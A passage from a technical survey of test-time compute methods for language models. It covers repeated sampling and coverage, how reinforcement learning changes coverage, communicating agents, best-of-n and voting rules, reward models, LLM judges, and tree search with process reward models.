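| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeated sampling added 15 points and planning added another 21. The columns compare equal numbers of finished programs but not equal computation, because PlanSearch also has to write observations, strategies and pseudocode.

### Reinforcement learning and coverage

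Wang and colleagues also noticed that models given extra training after the initial stage often beat the base models they started from on one attempt but not on many. Yue and colleagues (2025) made this central to a dispute about reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied training that rewards answers a program can check, and found that it improved single-attempt accuracy but often reduced the range of problems a model could solve with many attempts. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ones.

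Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves two problems with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02 on each attempt, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but expected coverage with 100 attempts falls from 93% to 50%.

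*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. If training samples eight answers to a problem with $p = 0.01$, there is a 92% chance that all eight are wrong and training has no correct answer to reinforce. It can then settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears.

Later measurements often show a modest loss of coverage. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a common training method lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found changes in both directions. One Qwen model trained on maths gained coverage on the BoxNet benchmark and lost it on AIME 2024, and adding programming problems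 to the training data reversed the result on a programming benchmark. The paper explains that coverage at $k$ attempts depends mostly on problems with success rates near $1/k$, and training can raise or lower those rates.

Some critics accept the numbers but dispute what they mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a sample as correct only if its reasoning is correct too, and by that measure training helped at every $k$. This is a good objection where guessing is easy, but it depends on judging the reasoning reliably, which is harder than checking a number. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) built a hybrid that uses both a base model and its trained version to write each answer. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 72.5% of the problems, the base model 68.3% and the trained model 66.8%, so the trained model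 contributed something useful that its own coverage did not reflect. Changing the trained model's temperature did not close the gap.

In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) blame the training method. They propose evolution strategies, which make many copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters, test each copy, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. The table shows how many problems each method gained and lost relative to the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

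| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 3 gained, 17 lost | 6 gained, 3 lost |
| Olympiad Bench | 33 gained, 49 lost | 56 gained, 15 lost |
| Minerva | 16 gained, 40 lost | 22 gained, 6 lost |

Some of these changes must be luck, since a problem with $p = 0.01$ goes unsolved in 128 attempts 28% of the time. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and the model lost 106 problems and gained 52 after reinforcement learning. On more than a quarter of the lost problems, the trained model gave almost the same wrong answer every time, so drawing more samples would hardly help.

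Hayes and colleagues work at the Cognizant AI Lab, which develops the evolution method. The reinforcement-learning model in this table came from another group, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. For a test on GSM8K, Hayes and colleagues trained both kinds of model themselves, and the evolution method usually did better once each model had more than two attempts.

Reinforcement learning can also train for coverage directly. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards the best answer in a set instead of the average answer, and reports that this keeps the outputs varied and solves more problems. So the usual methods often reduce coverage, but the loss isn't inevitable. Single-attempt accuracy may favour the wrong model for someone planning to draw hundreds of samples, so it is better to compare the base and trained models at that number.

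### Attempts that share findings

In the methods described so far, each attempt runs alone. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let several attempts exchange results as they ran. Each attempt was an agent, a language model that can run commands and see the results. The agents were identical, with no leader or assigned roles. Each claimed a different approach, posted its findings to a shared log, and was to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

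The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do well on this benchmark, so the researchers chose a weaker one with room to improve. Three communicating agents completed 4.6% of the games, about as many as 13 independent agents would. Five completed 8.0%, which would take 33 independent agents. The paper summarises this as $k$ communicating agents matching about $4k$ independent ones.

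The gains came from a few games, since teams of five completed only 4 of the 25. The most striking gain was in a game called LP85, which no agent completed in 64 solo runs but teams of five completed in 65% of their runs. Zero successes in 64 runs is compatible with a solo success rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

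Sharing results between agents helps most when a task has several stages. Suppose one agent would take 1 hour on the first stage and 9 on the second, and another would take 8 on the first and 2 on the second. Working alone, each needs 10 hours. If the first agent shares its result after an hour and the second continues from there, they finish in 3 hours. This works only if the agents can recognise progress, and in ARC-AGI-3 they could see when they had completed a level.

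On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, feedback during the work was less reliable, and communication gave no advantage over independent attempts. Pairs of communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, while at least one of two independent attempts succeeded on 62.4%. There were only two team runs and four solo runs of the benchmark, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because a success by either one counts, while the pair has to submit a single result.

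Communication has other drawbacks. Teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, although independent agents would have needed about four to five times as many tokens as a team to match its results. Independent agents did better at small budgets. In two games, five communicating agents did worse than a single agent when the five had to share one agent's allowance of moves.

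Sharing can also make attempts too similar. If $k$ agents end up in $g$ groups that each duplicate the same work, coverage is only $1-(1-p)^g$. With $p = 0.05$, 50 agents in 10 groups have a 40% chance of success, instead of the 92% they would have if they all worked independently. The pass@k estimator doesn't apply to the members of a team, because their results are not independent. To measure how often a team succeeds, you have to run the whole team several times.

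### Finding the correct sample

Treating coverage as the share of problems solved assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. This is realistic for formal proofs, because a proof checker can test every candidate. Higher coverage then means more solved problems. Unit tests are nearly as good, but they can pass wrong programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that such errors cap accuracy however many samples you draw.

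New maths word problems have no such checker. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick one answer from each set of samples, using majority votes and a reward model. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems correct to 41.41%.

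## Choosing one answer from many

A program that has sampled many candidate answers needs evidence about which ones are good and a rule for using that evidence to choose one. The rules are simple enough to analyse exactly, but the evidence is usually the weak point.

### Best-of-n

The most common rule is best-of-n, which draws $n$ candidates independently from the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so we can describe a candidate by its quantile, the share of the generator's answers to that prompt that score no higher. If ties never occur, a single sample's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples falls below quantile $u$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its average quantile is $n/(n+1)$.

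The same fraction is the chance that the chosen answer outscores one fresh sample, because each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to have the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this win rate cannot exceed $n/(n+1)$. A high quantile doesn't guarantee a much better answer, though. If nearly all of a model's summaries are worth 7 out of 10, the one at quantile 0.99 may be worth 7 as well.

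### How far selection moves the output

Researchers measure how much selection changes a model's output with the KL divergence, in nats. Each answer has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under best-of-n to its probability under the generator. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing.

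For best-of-n, the ratio has a simple form. Selection makes an answer at quantile $u$ about $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. With $n = 4$, the answers at the very top become four times as likely, those in the middle half as likely, and those at quantile 0.25 one sixteenth as likely. The average of $\log u$ for the chosen answer is $-1/n$, so averaging $\log(nu^{n-1})$ gives

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

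| Samples | Average quantile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

Selection pressure grows slowly with the number of samples. Going from 4 samples to 100 requires 25 times as much generation and adds about 3 nats, and each further doubling adds at most 0.69 nats.

A small KL divergence means that the selected answers still resemble what the generator would have written, so selection is unlikely to have damaged its other abilities. Researchers can also use KL divergence to compare selection with reinforcement learning. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n achieved a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. They also note that Llama 2's developers used best-of-n answers as training examples, which moves the extra sampling from each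 request to training.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a generator outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a scorer scores 1 higher. With 100 samples, best-of-n almost always returns 1, which makes 1 twice as likely as before. The true divergence is therefore 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. The error arises because the samples contain repeats. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at $n = 100$ is at most 0.02 nats. The formula is therefore a good approximation for long texts but a poor one for multiple-choice questions.

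### Votes, pass marks and softer choices

Best-of-n is one of several related methods, which can select different answers from the same samples. Suppose six solutions to a maths problem end in 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20, and a reward model scores them 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, in that order.

| Rule | Needs comparable final answers | Needs a score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes | No | 12 (three votes) |
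| Score-weighted vote | Yes | Yes | 15 (total 1.5, against 1.2 and 0.9) |
| Accept the first that passes | No | Yes, or just pass/fail | 15 (with a pass mark of 0.75) |
| Best-of-n | No | Yes | 20 |
| Soft best-of-n | No | Yes | 20 with probability 65%, 15 with 33%, 12 with 2% |

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced majority vote, or self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They sampled 40 chains of thought per question and returned the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The method needs no scorer, but a program has to be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for summaries.

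As the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on whichever answer the generator gives most often. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong ones have 10% each, a vote among 40 samples almost always picks the correct answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and a single wrong one has 40%, extra samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. This is one reason coverage can keep rising while the accuracy of the chosen answer stays flat.

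A score-weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A popular answer can lose if its candidates score badly, and a single abnormally high score is less likely to decide the result than in best-of-n.

Accepting the first candidate that passes saves computation. With an exact checker and a success rate of 25% per sample, a program that stops at the first success draws four samples on average. Best-of-100 always draws 100, yet it succeeds no more often than a program that stops early and has the same limit of 100 samples. Stopping early saves the most computation when the program draws samples one after another, which takes longer than drawing them in parallel. If the scorer gives grades, someone also has to choose the pass mark.

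Soft best-of-n draws its answer at random from the candidates, favouring those with high scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines the probability of returning candidate $i$ as

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}},$$

where $r_i$ is its score. This is the formula that turns token scores into probabilities, with $\lambda$ as the temperature. The table uses $\lambda = 0.1$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero the method becomes best-of-n, and when $\lambda$ is very large it picks a candidate at random, which is the same as sampling once.

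Soft best-of-n gives finer control than ordinary best-of-n, which can be adjusted only through $n$. It can draw many samples without always choosing the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows with $\lambda$ fixed, its output approaches the distribution with the highest average score for its KL divergence, and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In an example with three possible outputs, ordinary best-of-n stayed well short of the best trade-off until $n$ was about 50. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that the softer choice helps most when the reward model is poor, because it relies less on the top score being right.

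### Exact checkers and unit tests

Where an exact checker exists, it determines which answers are correct, usually with little compute compared with generating them. But a proof checker checks only the formal statement it is given, so if someone has mistranslated the theorem into the formal language, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Papers often use "verifier" for programs that could not choose an answer to a new question because they need the correct answer in advance. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, uses the word for an exact text match, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a language model that compares an answer with the reference answer, and running test cases. Of these, only running test cases does not require the correct answer. When judging a claim about selection, it therefore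 matters whether the scorer had access to the reference answer.

Unit tests take work to write and machine time to run, and they check a program only on the tested inputs. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) used them in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* to test whether several attempts by a small model can replace one attempt by a large one. They sampled 50 programs per task from models in the Qwen2.5-Coder family and calculated the expected accuracy for fewer attempts. The selection program ran each candidate on visible tests. Among those that passed, it chose the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. The researchers then used separate hidden tests to judge whether the chosen program was correct.

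| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

7B and 32B stand for 7 and 32 billion parameters. On a server chip, the small model's eight attempts were 1.3 to 5.9 times faster than the large model's one and needed about a quarter of the memory. They were faster because a chip generating a single answer spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters, and several answers can share each fetch. But on two Apple computers, a 3B model needed 16 attempts to match a 14B model on LiveCodeBench, which made it slower than the larger model.

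These results don't show that small models with selection beat large ones in general, because the large model could make eight attempts too. A 14B model with eight attempts reached 79.4% on MBPP+. The comparison does show that someone with too little memory for the 32B model can match its single-attempt accuracy with a smaller model, provided good tests are available. The tests on BigCodeBench were unusually good because Galanti and colleagues split each task's tests into a visible part and a hidden part. A programmer starting a new project rarely has tests that resemble the real requirements so closely.

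They therefore also had the model write its own tests. The selection method, CodeT, groups programs that pass the same tests and weighs both the size of each group and the tests it passes. With a compressed version of the 7B model and 50 attempts, self-written tests did nearly as well as the supplied ones on MBPP+ (78.6% against 79.9%). On BigCodeBench they reached only 53.5%, against 67.9% with the supplied tests and 46.3% with a single attempt.

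### Reward models and the model's own confidence

Most maths word problems have no tests to run. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a second model to score solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each as correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained the scorer to predict the label. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the program returned the one the scorer rated most likely to be correct. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this kind of scorer an outcome-supervised reward model. Process reward models, which score individual steps, came later.

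On GSM8K, the trained scorer improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger, but it didn't help when the training set was small. Most of the work goes into collecting problems with known answers and training the scorer. After that, scoring a candidate takes only one pass through the model.

A reward model of this kind uses the whole solution, but its training labels are imperfect because a solution with faulty reasoning and a lucky final answer counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell, an early sign of over-optimisation.

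The score that takes the least extra computation is the generator's own confidence, since sampling already produces the token probabilities. A common version averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in a candidate. This measures how typical the text is for the model, which may have little to do with whether it is right. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by this kind of probability and got 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the 74.4% from counting votes equally. The model had given its correct and incorrect solutions similar probabilities. When they left out the correction for length, accuracy fell to 59.9%. Galanti and colleagues use confidence only to choose between programs that the tests do not distinguish.

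### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no training data of its own and can grade almost any text, including the log of an agent's work. It takes more compute per candidate than a reward model if it writes an analysis before each grade. Its grades can also be too coarse to separate similar candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge comparing pairs of attempts at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench V2 gave both attempts the same grade 26.7% of the time.

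Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the grade. Suppose a judge grading from 1 to 5 assigns one attempt a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, and assigns another attempt 80% and 20%. Taking the most likely grade gives both a 5. Averaging gives 4.6 and 4.8, which separates them. Kwok and colleagues combine this with a finer scale, repeated grading and several criteria:

$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{g=1}^{G} g\,p_{c,k}(g),$$

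where $p_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability of grade $g$ when the judge applies criterion $c$ for the $k$th time.

One study measured how often a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful attempt above a failed one. Guessing would give 50%. Replacing the coarsest scoring scale with a 20-level one raised this accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and repeating the grading 16 times raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. The study also replaced one general question with three narrower ones: whether the attempt met every requirement, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of errors. Each question alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4% accuracy, and averaging the three scores gave 78.3%.

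Repetition removes random error, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time. Fewer ties also don't always mean better choices. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. Two attempts produced faster queries, but only one had properly checked that the results matched. Over 100 gradings, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking those ties by coin toss would give about 56 correct choices. Averaging the probabilities left no ties and gave 69 correct choices on the same five-point scale and 77 on a 20-point scale. Those are gains of about 13 and 21 over the coin toss, much smaller than the number of ties removed.

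Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons, and with eight repeats and three criteria, each comparison involves 24 gradings. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by first arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours. Each candidate appears once as the first of a pair and once as the second, which offsets any bias the judge has toward one position. Every candidate is then compared only with the few leaders from that round. With three leaders, the total is 74 comparisons.

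The same researchers built TurboAgent, a program that applies this method to commercial models. It runs between a coding tool such as Claude Code and the company that supplies the model. TurboAgent sends each request several times in parallel and returns only the winning response, but the user pays for all of them.

A judge can also read all the candidates together. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for solving a set of grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. The system collected up to 29 candidates from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models received the puzzle as text in some attempts and as a picture in others, and in the rest they wrote a program to transform the grid.

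Three GPT-5.2 judges each read the reasoning behind every candidate, about 30,000 to 80,000 tokens in total, and picked two grids. A judge's first choice earned two points and its second choice one, and the two grids with the most points became the guesses. If the early candidates agreed strongly, the system stopped after generating eight. It stopped early on 37 of the 167 public test grids and got 36 of them right.

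On those 167 grids, the judges solved seven more than a majority vote over the same candidates would have. In one puzzle, twelve candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another, and only one was correct. The candidates differed on what happens at the edge of the grid, which the examples did not settle, so the judges used the two guesses to cover both possibilities. In another puzzle, they combined parts of several failed attempts into a correct grid that no candidate had produced.

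The judges also made the opposite mistake. In one puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test added walls. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges discarded the few that handled them correctly. The gain of seven is a rough estimate, because Land had tuned the system on these public puzzles and used only a single run to measure the benefit of judging.

On puzzles that Land had not seen, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task. The next best entry when the organisers announced the result in February 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task. The difference in score comes from using several models and more attempts, as well as from the judging. Land acknowledged that newer single models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and he expected them to narrow it further.

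### When checking is easier than producing

Choosing among sampled answers is useful only if recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Cobbe and colleagues justified their trained scorer partly by claiming that checking an answer is generally simpler than generating it. The Game of 24 is a clear example, because checking a solution takes far less work than finding one.

Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on what the scorer has to work with. If a candidate consists only of the number 616, a scorer without the reference answer has to solve the problem again. A full solution is easier to check because the scorer can follow each step, but it still has to notice any misreading of the question. To confirm that a summary omits nothing important, the scorer has to read the whole inquiry report, just as the writer did.

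Rejecting an answer is often much easier than confirming one, because a single failed check is enough to reject it, while an answer that passes many checks can still be wrong. In Land's puzzles, a program can check exactly whether a proposed rule reproduces the examples, but many rules that do so fail on the test grid. Judging the candidates therefore requires guessing which rule the puzzle's author intended, just as producing them did.

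Comparisons between models give the claim some support. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer. However, they suspected that the scorer often relied on rough signs of a good solution instead of checking it thoroughly. In the newer experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash selected usefully among attempts by GPT-5.5, a newer model. But even with three criteria, it misranked more than one pair in five, so telling good attempts from bad ones is not easy.

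### The gap between coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the ceiling for any method that returns one of its candidates. The accuracy of a random choice is the floor, and it equals the average accuracy of a single attempt. A selection method can then be judged by how much of the distance it recovers:

$$\frac{\text{selected accuracy} - \text{single-attempt accuracy}}{\text{coverage} - \text{single-attempt accuracy}}.$$

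The first two rows below come from Kwok and colleagues, who used an LLM judge. The other rows come from Galanti and colleagues, who used supplied tests to choose among 50 attempts by a heavily compressed 27B model.

| Task and candidates | Single attempt | Selected | Coverage | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
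| HumanEval+ | 85.5% | 93.9% | 98.2% | 66% |
| BigCodeBench | 19.2% | 63.4% | 72.3% | 83% |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.6% | 34.9% | 35.4% | 98% |

Tests recovered far more than the judge did. The tasks and models differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison, but you would expect tests to do better because they run the program, while the judge only reads about it.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge scored 2.1 points above the average of the three models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone, and the judge beat it by 1.4 points, or about seven of the 500 issues.

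A failure can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Galanti and colleagues distinguish three for the case where the model writes its own tests. First, there may be no correct program among the candidates. Second, a correct program and an incorrect one may get identical test results. For example, if the task is to sort a list and no test contains a repeated number, a program that sorts the list but deletes repeats will get the same results as a correct one. Third, the tests may distinguish the programs, but the selection rule may still choose the wrong one.

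They estimated the size of each problem using 500 candidates per task. An ideal rule that used only the test results would have fallen 5.4 to 18.6 points short of coverage, depending on the benchmark. CodeT fell 4.3 to 7.7 points short of that ideal rule. On BigCodeBench, the main obstacle was that the tests failed to separate good programs from bad ones, so better tests would help more than a better voting rule. On LiveCodeBench, no scorer could have helped with 57% of the tasks, because none of the 500 candidates for those tasks was correct.

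The failures on Land's puzzles were more evenly split. His system failed on 39 of the 167 grids. In 22 of these, none of the candidates was correct, and in the other 17 the judges passed over a correct one.

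## Branching on partial answers

Choosing better among the candidates can't help if none of them is correct. Tree search uses the scorer earlier, on unfinished answers, so that the program can drop a bad start and use its computation on a better one. This only works if the scorer gives bad starts lower scores than good ones.

### The unit of branching

The developer must first decide how much text the generator writes between choices. Suppose an answer is 600 tokens long, and at each choice the program considers five options and keeps one.

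| Unit | Choices per answer | Options to score |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 600 | 3,000 |
| A sentence of 20 tokens | 30 | 150 |
| A reasoning step of 60 tokens | 10 | 50 |
| A whole draft | 1 | 5 |

The generator writes 3,000 tokens in every row, so using smaller units mainly adds scoring. The scorer may also have to read the whole text so far each time, but the program can catch mistakes sooner. With whole drafts, an error in the second sentence goes undetected until the generator has written another 560 tokens.

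Programs that branch at each token usually rank continuations by the generator's own probabilities instead of using a separate scorer. For larger steps, the choice of unit depends on the task. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) used one clause of a database query or one line of Python. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) split ordinary reasoning by fixed rules, which gave an average of 3 steps per answer on science questions and 10.5 on logic puzzles.

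### Beam search and tree of thoughts

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, $b$, and extends them all in parallel. At each step the program scores $K$ candidates, keeps the best $b$, and has the generator write $K/b$ continuations of each, which makes $K$ candidates again. With $K = 64$ and $b = 8$, each partial answer that is kept gets eight continuations.

Tree of thoughts with breadth-first exploration works in much the same way, using the language model's own ratings as scores. Here is a small tree for the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The generator has proposed three possible first equations, and the scores are made up.

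| First equation | Numbers left | Score | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 0.7 | No |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | 0.2 | No |

With $b = 1$ the program keeps only 4 + 9 = 13 and fails. With $b = 2$ it keeps the first two equations. The generator might then continue the first with 13 + 13 = 26 or 13 − 10 = 3, and the second with 4 + 4 = 8 or 10 − 4 = 6. The last of these leaves 4 and 6. Two numbers are much easier to judge than three, so a reasonable scorer ranks this pair first, and the final equation is 4 × 6 = 24.

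Depth-first exploration follows the most promising branch to its end and goes back when it fails. In this tree, it starts with 4 + 9 = 13, tries both continuations, returns to the original numbers and then takes 13 − 9 = 4. It can spend a long time in a bad branch, so Yao and colleagues had their program abandon any partial answer that scored below a threshold. A threshold of 0.65 here would remove the only equation that leads to a solution. Similarly, in their experiments with small crosswords, the program abandoned correct entries because of mistakes like treating the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda".

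### Monte Carlo tree search on text

Monte Carlo tree search returns to the top of the tree in every round and uses the results so far to decide where to look next. With a language model, the generator's probabilities can take the place of AlphaGo's policy network. The program then chooses the step with the highest value of

$$Q + cP\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}.$$

$Q$ is the average reward from playouts through that step (zero before the first playout), $P$ is the generator's probability for the step, and $n$ is the number of visits to it. $N$ is the number of visits to the partial answer that the step extends, including the visit that added the options to the tree, and $c$ again sets how much the search explores. Wei and colleagues list language-model methods that use the generator's probabilities in a similar way.

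Suppose $c = 1$ and the generator assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three equations above. In each playout, the generator writes the rest of the answer. As in *Everything of Thoughts*, the reward is 1 for a valid solution and −1 for anything else.

| Round | 4 + 9 | 13 − 9 | 4 × 9 | Program tries | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4 + 9 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.65 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 13 − 9 | −1 |
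| 3 | −0.57 | −0.74 | 0.35 | 4 × 9 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.70 | −0.80 | 4 + 9 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.63 | −0.66 | −0.78 | 4 + 9 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.69 | −0.63 | −0.76 | 13 − 9 | 1 |

In round 2 the program picks the right start, but the generator continues with 4 + 4 = 8 and 8 + 10 = 18. The bonus for rarely visited steps brings the program back in round 6, and this time the generator finds the solution. (The table only follows the first equation. A full program uses the same rule to choose the second.)

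The search can stop there because the puzzle has an exact goal test and no opponent. In Go, one won playout is weak evidence, since the opponent might have had a better reply. Without an exact test, the program would continue, and the average for 13 − 9 would be 0. Some programs carry the best result up the tree instead of the average, which would give this start a value of 1. Wei and colleagues recommend using the best result for tasks with a reliable pass/fail check, such as code with tests, and the average where scores are noisy.

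### Scoring a partial answer

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. Early work compared labelling steps with labelling only final answers. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that the two gave similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school maths, but that correct reasoning required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems. When they used the resulting model to choose among many finished solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model. This is good evidence for step labels, although the model was choosing between complete answers, not guiding a tree search.

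Human labels are expensive, so developers often make labels from playouts. Fadeeva and colleagues had a generator write ten continuations of each partial solution in their training data, then labeled the partial solution with the share that reached the right answer. A model trained on these labels predicts the chance of success in one pass, without generating new continuations. For a narrow task, the training data can come from the task itself, as when *Everything of Thoughts* trained its networks on 1,225 Game of 24 puzzles.

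The easiest method to set up is having the language model rate its own partial answers, but those ratings can be very poor. *Boosting of Thoughts* (2024) includes an attempt to make 24 from 3, 5, 6 and 8. The model multiplied 5 by 6, divided the result by 3 and multiplied by 8, which gives 80. It rated every step 0.9 and described 80 as "mathematically equal to 24". The puzzle has a solution, 6 × 8 ÷ (5 − 3), but the model could no longer reach 24 after its first step, which left 3, 8 and 30.

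A program can also run playouts during the search and score the finished answers. Chen and colleagues did this because, in preliminary tests, their models struggled to judge unfinished programs. This method required writing many complete programs to evaluate a single line.

### What a step is worth

A step's score can represent either whether the step is correct or whether the answer will turn out right if the generator continues from there. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step which restates the problem is correct but brings the solution no closer. Conversely, a step with an error may still lead to a right answer if the model corrects the error later.

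Whether partial answers are scored by step correctness or by predicted success can matter a lot. Fadeeva and colleagues ran beam search with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on five benchmarks, using two scorers built from the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths. Scoring by step correctness gave an average accuracy of 46.0%, slightly worse than the 47.9% from a single unguided sample, while scoring by predicted success gave 58.7%. Step correctness beat a single sample on maths problems, but the losses came from science, commonsense and logic questions.

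A partial answer's chance of success is less well defined than the value of a Go position. A Go position has a value under perfect play, whoever is playing. Defining the value of a partial answer the same way would assume a perfect writer, who could add "the above is wrong" to any text and start again, so every partial answer would get the highest value. A useful definition therefore has to specify which model will continue the text, at what temperature, and how much more it may write. The same half-finished proof might lead to a correct answer 5% of the time with a small model and 60% with a large one. A scorer trained on one model's continuations can therefore misjudge another model's chance of success.

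The Game of 24 avoids this problem when the format forbids corrections, because a number is gone once the model has used it.

### How pruning errors add up

Suppose only one branch at each step leads to a correct answer, and the scorer keeps that branch 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the branch survives five steps with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, and ten steps with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Splitting the same answer into 30 sentences, with a choice at each one, would reduce the probability to 4%, unless the scorer is more reliable on sentences. The scorer would have to keep the correct branch 97.7% of the time at each choice for the branch to have an even chance of surviving all 30.

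Real searches have some protection against accumulating errors because there are often several correct ways to continue, and with $b = 5$ a correct branch only has to be among the five highest-scoring. Running the whole search again also helps if the errors are random. Errors don't accumulate in best-of-n, because the scorer is used only once, to choose among complete answers.

### Early results and the accuracy of the scorer

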